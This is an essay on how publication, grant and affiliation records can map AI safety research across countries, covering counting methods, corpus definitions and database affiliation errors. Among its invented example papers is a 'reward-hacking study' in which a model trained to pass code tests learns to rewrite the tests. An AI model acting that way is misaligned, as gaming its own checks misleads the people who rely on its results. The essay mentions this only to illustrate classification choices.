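# Using co-authorship, grant and affiliation records to map AI safety research across countries

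## What publication, grant and affiliation records can say about where research happens

AI safety research is meant to prevent harmful or unintended behaviour of AI systems. Some researchers test systems, for example to find out whether a language model can help a novice break into a computer network. Developers filter weapons-related material out of a model's training text, or train the model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Other researchers build monitors that track a running system and can halt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, groups the field under risk assessment, development, control after release, and the resilience of society to failures and misuse. It leaves out policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving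 cars. Other studies define the field differently, and every count of safety papers or safety researchers depends on the definition used.

Alignment research is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, a community or society as a whole.

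AI safety researchers work in university departments, in companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and in charities. Anyone who wants to count and locate them has to piece together information from papers, grant announcements, staff pages and CVs, which exist for other purposes.

### Who wants to know

Governments have the most obvious interest in knowing where safety research happens. A system that fails in one country, or that criminals misuse there, can do damage in another. The Singapore agenda therefore argues that even competing nations should collaborate on some safety research, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. A ministry that follows this advice by seeking a foreign partner to test models needs to know which countries have people who do this work.

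Other officials look at the same links with suspicion. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the risks of cooperation between rivals. Some safety techniques also make models perform better. Tests of a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons involve state secrets, and a partner could plant a backdoor in software that both sides use. National guidance for academics therefore tends to ask them to consider a foreign colleague's possible military links and to check names against sanctions lists. Officials who hope for more cooperation and those who fear leaks would both want a map of who works with whom, but only the first group would welcome evidence of strong links between two countries.

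Researchers' movement between countries matters to governments because they control visas. A writer in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, calls talent one of the core drivers of AI progress and warns of the harm if immigration policy repels foreign-trained experts. The writer is discussing AI researchers in general, a small share of whom specialize in safety.

A foundation with money for ten people can pay for doctorates where students already are, or for fellowships that bring them to an established laboratory. The better choice depends on where people train and whether they stay. Researchers want to find collaborators, and students want to know where to apply.

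### Stock, tie and flow

The question of where AI safety research happens may mean any of three things. The first is how many researchers are in a place at one time, which is a *stock*. The second is who works with whom. Two people, institutions or countries have a *co-authorship tie* when they appear on the same paper. The third is how many researchers move from one place to another during a stated period, which is a *flow*.

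These are different quantities in different units, and one is a poor guide to another. Stock and flow at least obey an identity:

stock at the end = stock at the start + people who enter the field + arrivals from abroad − people who leave the field − departures abroad

If a country with 100 safety researchers trains 30 new ones in a year and loses 30 to foreign laboratories, head counts at the start and end of the year will both be 100 and won't show the departures. Similarly, a rising head count doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are immigrating.

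A country's co-authorship ties need not match the size of its research community. A few well-connected people can link a small country to many others, while a large community that writes mostly in its own language and with compatriots may have few ties abroad. Some cooperation also produces no co-authorship ties. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties agree on goals and pursue them in parallel, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. Their example of coordination is a ministerial statement that 27 nations and the European Union signed in Seoul, and their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. The Seoul statement produced no co-authorship ties, and a joint test produces them only if somebody writes it up under both institutes' names.

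Labour statistics typically distinguish stocks from flows, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, organises its data on science and technology workers this way. *Towards a global scientific brain* (2016), a study of how to measure researchers' mobility, concluded that for science as a whole, national surveys and registries give a fairly good picture of stocks, with quality varying by country, but that flows are much less well understood. For AI safety, even stocks are hard to measure because official categories are too coarse. The National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025), part of the US government's regular statistical report on science, sorts papers into 14 fields, one of which covers all of computer and information science.

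### What each kind of record holds

A database entry for a paper usually gives the title, the authors, their institutions, the references and the date. The institution listed for an author is that author's *affiliation* on the paper, and its address supplies the country. Analysts use affiliations to measure all three quantities. They count distinct authors by address to estimate a stock of researchers, compare the addresses on a single paper to find ties, and follow one author's addresses from year to year to infer a move. In its bibliometric indicators, the OECD (2025), the economic organisation of mostly rich countries, describes collaboration as "implied by multiple affiliations" and mobility as "implied by author affiliation changes over time".

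Even a correct address may not show where the research took place. The National Science Board notes that authors may hold honorary affiliations or may have moved. (Databases add errors of their own, such as merging two people with the same name.) The two documents above show how affiliations can mislead. The February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues lists Sören Mindermann, one of the advisers to the chair, under Mila, the Quebec AI institute. The Singapore agenda of July 2026 lists him under the University of Cambridge. A program that compared the two would record a move from Canada to Britain between February and July. He may have moved then, but he may also have held both posts, or the first listing may date from 2025, when he advised on the planning of the report.

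A grant record typically names the funder, recipient, sum, period and purpose. *Grant participation* means being named on a grant as a recipient, partner or investigator. Grants precede the research and its papers, so a grant record can reveal a new group a year or two before its first publication. Grant records also show who funds the research, which a paper may mention only in its acknowledgements. Their main limitation is that they omit research done without a grant, most importantly research that companies fund from their own budgets.

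**Staff and career records** include laboratories' staff pages, lists of fellows, CVs, professional profiles, surveys and interviews. They cover people who never publish, and CVs give dates for degrees and jobs, but the records take a lot of work to collect and analyse. *Scientific mobility indicators in practice* (2018) describes studies of this kind as insightful but slow and expensive, and says they produce a fragmented picture when policymakers want a global one. It credits the sociologist Grit Laudel with proposing in 2003 that analysts instead infer moves from the affiliations listed on papers.

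### One career, several maps

Kavita is an invented researcher. She earned her first degree in Delhi in 2015, then did a doctorate at Oxford from 2016 to 2020 and published one paper there in 2019. In 2021 she joined a laboratory in San Francisco. A US foundation gave her a grant in 2022, and in 2023 she published a paper with an author at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

| Record | What it shows | What is absent |
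|---|---|---|
| Oxford paper, 2019 | A researcher in Britain | Her Indian degree |
| Foundation grant, 2022 | A US funder paying for work in the US | India, Britain, the Tsinghua co-author |
| Joint paper, 2023 | A researcher in the US and a US–China tie | India, Britain |
| Laboratory's staff page | A member of staff in the US today | Where she came from and whom she writes with |
| CV | India, Britain and the US, in order | Most of her informal collaborations |

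In a count of researchers by country for 2023, the joint paper, the staff page and the CV all place Kavita in the United States. In 2022 these sources would have conflicted, because she was already in San Francisco but her only paper gave an Oxford address. A count based on publications would have placed her in Britain, and might have kept her there indefinitely if her employer had kept its research private.

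Her move is harder to classify because its starting point depends on the definition of origin. Most studies of AI talent use the country of the first degree as a person's *country of origin*, so they would record her move as India to the United States. *The many faces of mobility* (Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2018) defines origin as the country on a researcher's first publication, which it treats as the likely place of academic training and expressly not as birthplace or nationality. By that rule Kavita's origin is Britain, and India never appears. For its data on flows between countries, the OECD compares an author's first and last recorded publications within a fixed window, 2009 to 2023 in the 2025 version, and ignores everything between them. This also records a move from Britain to the United States. But if she had published a paper as an undergraduate in Delhi, the OECD's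 method would record a move from India to the United States and leave out Oxford. Without the 2023 paper she would not be in the OECD data at all, because an author needs at least two documents to be included.

If she keeps a visiting post at Oxford and puts both addresses on her papers, Robinson-Garcia and colleagues would class her as a "traveler", someone who gains an affiliation abroad without losing the original one. They would call her a "migrant" only once the Oxford address disappeared. Their approach picks up part-time and double appointments that a simple before-and-after comparison would miss. But it still depends on her publishing at the right times, and it can't detect a stay abroad that leads to no paper.

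The tie with Tsinghua is firm evidence only that two people put their names to a paper. It doesn't show what they did together. Ponomariov and Boardman (2016) point out in *What is co-authorship?* that people become authors for many reasons other than collaboration. The Tsinghua author might have supplied a dataset and never spoken to Kavita. Or the two might have shared an office at Oxford, in which case the US–China tie began in Britain.

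A researcher in San Francisco may talk every week to a former colleague in Oxford who reads all her drafts, yet no record of a US–British tie exists. Laudel, in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, interviewed scientists and found that about half of their collaborations were invisible in formal channels because nobody received credit for them, while about a third earned only an acknowledgement. She did not study AI safety researchers, so the proportions may differ for them, but the problem probably exists in their field too, since much of its discussion takes place inside companies. Records can also suggest cooperation between countries when only one person did the work. Katz and Martin, in *What is Research Collaboration?*, observe that international collaboration need not involve two individuals. For example, a paper that one researcher writes alone can look like cooperation between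 two countries if she lists addresses in San Francisco and Oxford.

### Sharing out the credit for a paper

Suppose Kavita's next paper has four authors: herself and a colleague in San Francisco, her former supervisor in Oxford, and the co-author at Tsinghua. Their addresses make two of them US authors, one British and one Chinese, regardless of nationality. To count papers by country, we have to decide how much of this paper to credit to each.

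Under *whole counting*, every country on a paper receives credit for one full paper. Under *fractional counting*, the countries share the credit for one paper, normally in proportion to their authors, so a country where *n* of the paper's *N* authors have addresses receives *n*/*N*.

| Country | Authors | Whole counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
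| China | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 1 |

When a paper has authors in three countries, whole counting credits each country with one paper, so the total comes to three. This is a problem when dividing the world's output among countries, but not when identifying which countries took part. The glossary of *Publications Output*, from NCSES, the US federal agency for science statistics, describes fractional counting as a measure of contribution and whole counting as a measure of participation. The National Science Board therefore uses fractional counts for national output and whole counts for international collaboration, and warns that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

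The choice between whole and fractional counting can reverse a ranking of countries. Suppose one country produces 10 papers with no foreign authors, and a second supplies one of the four authors on each of 16 papers. The second country leads 16 to 10 under whole counting but trails 4 to 10 under fractional counting. Small countries whose researchers mostly join foreign teams therefore look much stronger under whole counting. Fractional counting is partly arbitrary too, because it gives equal credit to the author who ran every experiment and the one who commented on a draft. It also requires a rule for people with two addresses. If one of four authors lists both San Francisco and Oxford, her quarter of the paper might go to one country or be split into an eighth for each.

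A paper with authors in *k* countries creates *k*(*k* − 1)/2 links between countries. The four-author paper, for example, links three pairs (US–UK, US–China and UK–China). The National Science Board's network method gives each link a weight of one, regardless of the number of authors. If a study included the Singapore agenda and counted all its contributors as authors, that one document from 13 countries would add 78 links, many of them between countries whose contributors may only have commented on the same draft.

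## Deciding which papers count as AI safety research

Researchers have to choose a set of papers, called a *corpus*, before they can count AI safety papers by country or link their authors. In an older field, they could start from specialist journals and subject codes. AI safety has no such standard list, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper on the term, found no consensus in practice on what makes a topic part of the field. Each team has therefore set its own criteria for which papers to include.

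Three invented papers help compare these boundaries. The *stop-sign attack* shows that small stickers on a stop sign can make a car's image classifier read it as a speed limit sign. The *hiring audit* tests a program that ranks job applicants and finds that it places women below equally qualified men. The *reward-hacking study* describes a model that is rewarded in training whenever its code passes a set of tests, and that learns to rewrite the tests. Each system does something its makers presumably didn't want, yet most corpora would leave out at least one of the papers.

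The simplest way to build a corpus is a keyword search. *AI safety* (2020), an early quantitative survey of the field, used a separate query for each topic. A paper on the stop-sign attack needed only the phrase "adversarial examples" to match. The fairness query also required the word "ethics", so it would miss a hiring audit that didn't use it. The query for reward hacking required "AI", which a paper about "reinforcement learning agents" may not contain. Later projects mostly use keywords as a first filter, then have people or language models read the results.

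### Training a classifier

The largest corpus comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that it contains about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research.

ETO developed its definition of AI safety research with CSET's analysts. *How we define AI safety tools* says a paper qualifies if its main subject is making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on malicious inputs, unwanted bias, explainability, badly specified rewards, alignment, monitoring and testing. The definition normally excludes arguments about what fairness ought to mean, most work on privacy, most policy research and all research agendas. ETO deliberately made it broad to cover many people's ideas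 of the field, and warns readers with a narrower idea that its figures may cover a different body of research.

ETO searches a database of 280 million articles, too many for people to read, so it trained a model to imitate its staff's judgments. ETO's *Documentation* describes the steps. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. They then wrote 83 rough rules, most of which look for particular words, venues or dates. Software applied these rules to the marked articles and to 15,000 unmarked ones to produce provisional labels, and ETO trained a statistical model on those labels. The model classifies every English-language article that another model has already identified as AI research.

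Two figures describe how well such a model works:

precision = correctly flagged papers ÷ all flagged papers

recall = correctly flagged papers ÷ all safety papers, flagged or not

ETO checked its model against its staff's judgments and measured a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. At those rates, 1,000 flagged articles would include 731 real safety papers and 269 mistakes, and the model would have missed another 185 or so safety papers. The real total would be about 916, fairly close to 1,000 because the two kinds of error partly cancel. But if a ministry used the list to find experts, more than a quarter of the papers it looked at wouldn't be about AI safety.

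The real precision could be lower, because ETO took some of its test articles from conferences and workshops with a safety theme. Where safety papers are rarer, mistakes usually make up a larger share of the flagged articles. The staff's judgments are also not a very reliable standard. When other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first reader 75% of the time.

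Like any corpus of papers, this one leaves out secret military work and unpublished company research. It also leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, and many that appear only in journals based in China, which ETO and other organisations outside China can no longer access. ETO's *Documentation* for a companion dataset explains that the same model labels papers in OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly papers, so anyone who uses those labels adopts ETO's judgement of what counts as AI safety research.

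### Following citations

Papers on the same problem tend to cite each other even when their authors use different words for it. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used these citations to find work that a keyword search would miss. CSET had already grouped the scientific literature into clusters of papers linked by citations. They looked for clusters on three topics: robustness (keeping systems reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and reward learning (having a model infer what people want).

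Toner and Acharya took search terms from three overviews of the field, including a DeepMind blog post and a list of topics from the funder Open Philanthropy. They found 42 clusters of papers in which at least 5% of papers contained one of the terms and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of abstracts from each and dropped every cluster in which fewer than 40% of papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

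Including whole clusters also brought in irrelevant papers. If we weight the authors' estimates by cluster size, precision was about 92% for robustness, 84% for interpretability and 72% for reward learning. The last figure is doubtful because the report lists one reward-learning cluster as 81% relevant in one table and 56% in another. With the lower estimates, precision for reward learning falls to 63%. Much of the reward-learning work was about robots that copy human demonstrations, and the authors weren't sure it belonged.

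The method left out relevant papers that fell in the wrong cluster. Toner and Acharya give the example of work on reward learning with deep reinforcement learning, which might be grouped with thousands of ordinary papers on that technique. A reward-hacking study could easily be missed in the same way, even though the search terms included "wireheading" and "specification gaming", which describe closely related behaviour. The method is also hard to repeat because CSET updated its map before the report came out, and the original clusters no longer exist in the same form.

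Corpora of similar size may contain different papers. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes how Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco searched for research on "trustworthy AI" using keywords from NIST, the US standards agency. Their 18 clusters contained 29,858 articles from five years, while ETO's safety corpus then contained about 30,000 from a similar period. ETO says the two definitions only partly overlap, so the similar totals are not evidence that both would identify the same researchers.

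### Choosing conferences, organisations or single papers

An analyst can also limit the search to places where safety researchers are likely to publish. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or security. They wrote lists of 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords, which two graduate researchers reviewed, and found 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

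Roytburg and Miller tested the two filters separately. The keywords caught 91% of 75 known safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41%, so they added the language model. The false-positive rate must be lower among ordinary papers, because only 13% of papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, passed the keyword filter. To test the second filter, two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed closely with it and with each other. Both tests probably overstate the method's accuracy. The known safety papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords, and the 120 decisions covered only papers that had passed the keyword filter, so checking them couldn't identify safety papers that the keywords had missed.

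The choice of venues leaves out journals, company reports and preprints, which are papers that authors post online before or instead of peer review. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints partly to avoid counting the same work twice. None of the 12 conferences is devoted to computer vision, though computer vision conferences probably publish many papers on attacks on image classifiers.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* is a 2026 project with a similar design and a narrower definition of safety. It used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences since 2019, without a keyword filter. The model classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as safety. Fairness and "truthfulness, reliability & XAI" (explainable AI) are separate classes. The project publishes the model's reasoning for each paper, so readers can check decisions they doubt.

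In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) relied partly on a list of organisations instead of venues. Their safety corpus has 1,780 papers and began with their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). For that review, they searched two commercial indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, and followed references from 11 influential papers. They rejected papers that didn't focus on AI, had no stated motive of making AI safe, or concerned one narrow application. Because of the motive test, two papers reporting the same experiment could be classified differently if only one stated a safety motive in its introduction.

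Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added papers to this collection from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers whom earlier surveys had named. This brought in preprints, which matter in a field where many results never reach a journal. It also made inclusion depend partly on country, because most of the organisations are American or British, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute. The only Chinese entry covers two groups at Tsinghua University. Papers from other Chinese groups can still enter through the two indexes, but a preprint from Fudan or Peking University is much less likely to be included than one from Berkeley.

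Organisation lists also miss many safety papers. The 2026 conference project team checked some 2,300 safety papers against its own list of safety organisations and funders, and found a connection for only about 600. For 2026 alone, it found one for 150 of 954. Even allowing for the 10% of affiliations that the team thinks it missed, most safety papers at these conferences come from people outside the recognised safety organisations. A map based on such a list would therefore show the established community but miss much of the growth around it.

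The smallest corpus, used in *What holds AI safety together?*, contains 200 papers that social science PhD students at Columbia University picked by hand, aiming to capture what practitioners regard as the core of the field. They started from landmark papers, followed discussions on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and compared the result with four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. They avoided keywords because they feared these would distort the picture of a fragmented field. They then published the list and asked readers what was missing.

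One reader replied that MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers, and that adding the output of similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another objected that the reading lists reflected one community's view of what matters. The students answered, correctly, that every hand-picked sample is opinionated, but this sample's slant matters for geography because all four lists are in English and come from American institutions or a forum with close ties to them. The canon is useful for studying the people whom that community reads, but it is little help in estimating how many safety researchers work in Seoul or Shanghai.

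### The three papers under each rule

| Method | Stop-sign attack | Hiring audit | Reward-hacking study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO's classifier | In | In | In |
| Citation clusters | In | Out | Depends on what it cites |
| Twelve conferences | In if accepted there and the abstract contains a listed term | In, usually as ethics | In if accepted there |
| Three conferences | Could count as safety or as reliability | Out, as fairness | In if accepted there |
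| Indexes and organisations | In if it offers general lessons | Out, or in the separate ethics corpus | In if the search or the list reaches it |
| Hand-picked canon | Only if famous | Unlikely | Only if famous |

The written rules should give these results, but ETO's model could still get any of the three wrong. The hiring audit's classification depends most on the definition used. ETO counts it as safety research because biased rankings are an unwanted side effect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would put it in their ethics corpus if it appeared at one of two specialist conferences; otherwise, they would probably leave it out entirely.

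Whether the stop-sign attack paper counts as safety research depends on small details of wording. Roytburg and Miller's safety list contains "adversarial testing" and "AI robustness" but not "adversarial example", the usual term for such an attack. The list also contains the word "testing" on its own, so the paper might be counted by accident. The same word could change the hiring audit's label from ethics to mixed, because the label depends on which keywords match.

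Everyone's definition covers the reward-hacking study. It can still go missing because of where its authors published it or whom they cited.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security depending on context, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that this often makes it unclear which kind of risk a Chinese writer has in mind. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) uses "safety" for harm that AI systems may cause, through accidents or misuse, and "security" for protecting the systems themselves from attack. Where the meaning is unclear in a Chinese text, Concordia translates the term as "AI safety/security".

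Tampering with a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it is a security problem, and it is also a safety problem because the car may then hit a pedestrian. Concordia counts robustness to such attacks as safety, but excludes the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data security and the physical security of data centres.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a search for the Chinese term for AI safety would also return many papers on data protection and other security topics, lowering precision for China. An English search for "AI safety" misses papers by Chinese authors who translate *anquan* as "security". For example, one of the 11 groups that Concordia identified as key to Chinese safety research is the AI Security Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

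English usage is only somewhat clearer. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) found in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that technical and policy writers often use "safety" and "security" interchangeably. A model that reads abstracts depends less on which word a paper uses, but its instructions still have to separate the two topics. Roytburg and Miller told their model to reject papers about traditional cybersecurity threats.

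Toner and Acharya repeated some searches with Chinese translations of their keywords to check whether searching in English had missed any clusters. They found no new ones and concluded that Chinese researchers on these topics either published in English or cited enough English work to land in the same clusters. This is mildly reassuring for 2022, when CSET's data included a large Chinese database, China National Knowledge Infrastructure, but ETO's current list of sources doesn't include it.

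Concordia's own corpus covers papers with substantial Chinese authorship from April 2023 to May 2024, but only those on large models or on models for scientific research. Concordia chose this limit to keep the set clearly defined, accepting that it would exclude many relevant papers on smaller models, such as a Chinese paper on a stop-sign attack. ETO would count that paper if it had an English abstract. Concordia's Chinese total and ETO's American total therefore cover two different fields.

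### How the boundary changes a ranking

Countries specialise in different topics, so changing the definition of AI safety research changes their shares of it. In Toner and Acharya's clusters, the United States led on all three topics, but China was much stronger in robustness than in interpretability, where the European Union came a close second. A definition that excludes attacks on image classifiers would probably reduce China's share more than Europe's.

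Classification errors can also distort comparisons between countries. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 papers from country A and 500 from country B. Reading a sample from each shows that 90% of A's flagged papers are about safety but only 60% of B's are, perhaps because B has many network-security researchers who use similar vocabulary. That leaves about 900 safety papers from A and 300 from B, a ratio of 3 to 1 rather than 2 to 1.

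That correction deals only with papers the classifier flagged by mistake. To allow for the ones it missed, we divide by recall:

estimated safety papers = flagged papers × precision ÷ recall

Suppose the classifier finds 80% of A's safety papers but only 40% of B's, because many of B's researchers publish in local journals.

| | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged papers | 1,000 | 500 | 2 to 1 |
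| Correctly flagged | 900 | 300 | 3 to 1 |
| Estimated total, including missed papers | 1,125 | 750 | 1.5 to 1 |

A's lead is now smaller than it first appeared. If recall for B were below about 27%, B would be ahead.

If the classifier has the same precision and recall in two countries, the ratio of their flagged papers is right. ETO's documentation gives one precision and one recall for the whole classifier, so its users can't tell whether this holds for, say, the United States and China. A reader could estimate precision fairly easily by checking 100 flagged papers from each country. If 60% of a country's sample turned out to be AI safety research, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way.

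Recall takes much more work to measure, because the reader has to look for safety papers among those the model did not flag. By ETO's figures, about four in every 1,000 unflagged AI articles would be safety papers. The search would also miss any in the Chinese journals that ETO can no longer obtain, because those papers are not in the database.

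## How databases assign authors to institutions and countries, and where they err

Most teams that count AI safety papers take authors' names and addresses from a database instead of reading each title page. The database's software has already sorted the printed text into author, institution and country.

Suppose the invented reward-hacking study has four authors. Wei Zhang is at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Emma Clarke is at Google DeepMind in London. Kavita lists two addresses, her laboratory in San Francisco and the University of Oxford. Tomasz Nowak lives in Kraków and has no employer, so he writes only "Independent researcher" under his name. To record this paper, a database has to obtain the text under each name, match it to an institution, find the institution's country and add the paper to the right person's profile.

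### Obtaining the affiliation text

OpenAlex usually gets affiliation text second-hand. Publishers deposit records of their papers with Crossref, a registry, and medical papers also appear in PubMed. If neither source supplies an affiliation, OpenAlex copies it from the publisher's web page. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (Lovakov and Sterligov, 2026) cites an estimate that about 40% of OpenAlex's 2025 journal articles outside PubMed depend on this copying.

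Affiliation data can be missing for many recent articles. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined 13.5 million articles in journals from 25 publishers. In OpenAlex's data from September 2025, 95% of the articles published in 2023 had a linked institution, but only 61% of those published in 2025 did. When OpenAlex released a rebuilt version of its database that November, the shares fell to 84% and 54%. Among 2025 articles from Elsevier, the largest publisher in the sample, 6.3% had a linked institution. Jahn suspects that some publishers don't give Crossref their authors' affiliations and that OpenAlex also had technical faults.

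OpenAlex has probably recovered much of the missing text since then. In October 2026, Lovakov and Sterligov compared it with Scopus, Elsevier's commercial database, for 200 German institutions and 630 leading journals. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers for 2020 to 2025, and 6.6% fewer for 2025 alone.

They also looked at 67 combinations of an institution and a journal where the databases disagreed badly. For these combinations, Scopus had 4,645 links that OpenAlex lacked. OpenAlex seemed to have lost the relevant author's affiliation in 34% of these cases, and had no affiliation text for any author in 23%. There were only two cases where it had the institution's name but failed to match it. For established universities, then, missing text causes far more missing links than bad matching does.

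The two databases still ranked the German institutions almost identically. Missing affiliations probably distort a map of collaboration more than a ranking, because a paper that loses one author's affiliation may also lose a country. The losses were heavy in physics journals whose papers have very large teams. For *Physics Letters B*, OpenAlex lacked 53% of the links in Scopus. Few AI safety papers have that many authors, but consensus reports with dozens of authors could lose affiliations in the same way, and a map would then understate international cooperation.

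Commercial databases have had missing affiliations too. *The prevalence and impact of university affiliation discrepancies* (2021) cites a finding that in 2015, 7.6% of the records in Web of Science's main science index had no affiliation, but adds that the problem has largely disappeared.

Language models have made it practical to fill this gap on a large scale by reading affiliations from the papers themselves. COMET (2026), an open-metadata project, trained a small model to extract affiliations from every paper posted up to December 2025 on arXiv, the preprint server that most machine-learning researchers use. This leaves out papers that appeared only elsewhere, and no model can extract an affiliation that a paper doesn't give. Free access to PDFs hasn't closed the gap by itself. Lovakov and Sterligov found that OpenAlex trailed Scopus by 8.1% in open-access journals, slightly more than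 in the whole sample.

### Matching the text to an institution

Authors have written the name and address of the University of British Columbia in almost 200,000 different ways, according to OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem*. The variants include abbreviations, translations and typing errors. OpenAlex tries to match every affiliation string to an entry in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open list of universities, companies and other research organizations.

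OpenAlex's *Raw affiliation strings* describes how the database has matched affiliations to institutions since 28 September 2026. For each affiliation string, the software finds about 18 candidate institutions, scores them, and selects none, one or several. It picks exactly the right set for 89% of a random sample of strings, compared with 73% for the previous version. If an institution's output jumps between a map made in 2025 and one made in 2027, the new software may be part of the reason.

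OpenAlex puts its precision above 98% and its recall above 90% when matching papers to most academic institutions. Matching is less accurate for companies and small institutes because they have short names, few papers, and often no entry in the Research Organization Registry (ROR). OpenAlex staff told ROR (2023) that they had chosen to exclude institutions without an entry. A new safety charity may therefore have no institutional record, or OpenAlex may assign its papers to another organisation with a similar name. Even a university-level institution can have many false matches. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, describes a check on the French engineering school École des Ponts. OpenAlex found 93% of the school's output, but 24% of the papers it returned belonged to other institutions.

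False matches are especially dangerous for officials looking for suspicious foreign links. OpenAlex compared its data with government watch lists and removed 6,191 false matches to 192 listed organisations. One had connected a Japanese engineering company to a Chinese entity on a US trade blacklist because both names contained words like "system equipment". A security review could have wrongly linked a Japanese author to the Chinese entity as a result.

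For AI safety, the most important error may involve Anthropic's papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five American-owned companies and six American universities. It found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex. Anthropic's staff post many of their papers on arXiv, and OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers, so OpenAlex probably had the papers but did not link them to the company. Such errors understate companies' share of safety research and, because so many of the companies are American, probably the US total too.

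An analyst can bypass the matcher by searching the printed text for a company's name, which OpenAlex allows. This finds only organisations the analyst thinks to search for, and a name made of common words will also return unrelated results.

### Is Google DeepMind British or American?

When OpenAlex matches an address to an institution, it takes the country from the institution's registry entry. OpenAlex's *Institutions* explains that the software uses the country in the printed address only if it can't find a match. This rule works for a university with one campus but can misplace people who work for a multinational company.

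OpenAlex can count a paper from Google DeepMind's London office as British or American, depending on which registry entry it matches to the author's address. Emma Clarke, for example, gives her address as "Google DeepMind, London". DeepMind has its own registry identifier, which Strauss and colleagues used to find its papers. If OpenAlex matches Clarke to DeepMind's entry and that entry lists Britain as the country, she counts as British, and so does a colleague in California who gives DeepMind as his employer. If it matches her to Google's American entry instead, she counts as American.

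ETO also uses the registry's country for its merged corpus, the database that its safety classifier searches. For organisations without an entry, it relies on its own model, and 28% of the distinct organisations in the corpus have no country assigned. The share of papers affected may be much smaller, since many of these organisations probably appear only once or twice. ETO doesn't group subsidiaries under a parent, so "Google UK" can remain separate from "Google". This makes it easier to count British staff under Britain but splits the company's total. OpenAlex records parents and subsidiaries. An analyst who adds DeepMind to Google and then uses the parent's country would count the whole London office under the United States.

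*Red alert* (2025) found that millions of Scopus records give an affiliation but no country, even though many of the addresses contain enough information to identify it.

Clarke lives in Britain, so a foundation choosing where to hold a workshop would count her there, but her employer's American parent matters more to a regulator who wants to know which government has most influence over the company. A map of expertise should use the place of work. Coding by headquarters would move researchers to the United States from Britain, Canada, France and other countries where American companies have laboratories. Coding by subsidiary can wrongly credit Britain with DeepMind's staff abroad.

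For large companies, the best remedy is to use the address printed on the paper instead of the registry's country. If that address gives only the company's name, someone has to look up the author's staff page or professional profile, which may show her current workplace rather than where she worked when she wrote the paper.

### Authors with two affiliations or none

Kavita's two addresses place her in both the United States and Britain. Strauss and colleagues allowed each author only one institution. They chose any of the 11 companies and universities in their study that the author listed, and otherwise the first institution in the list. This rule suited their comparison of companies with universities, but it would distort a map of countries, because an author with posts at Berkeley and Tsinghua would always count as American. Splitting her credit equally between the two countries avoids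 this bias but is still a guess about where she did the work. Records may also not show where visiting fellows did their work if they list only their home university.

Tomasz Nowak gives his affiliation only as "Independent researcher", so OpenAlex has no institution to match and no place name from which to assign a country. If he had added "Kraków, Poland", OpenAlex could still have assigned a country from the text. Authors like him are usually missing from a map of countries. This probably most affects the counts for places with few safety employers, where people interested in the field are more likely to work alone.

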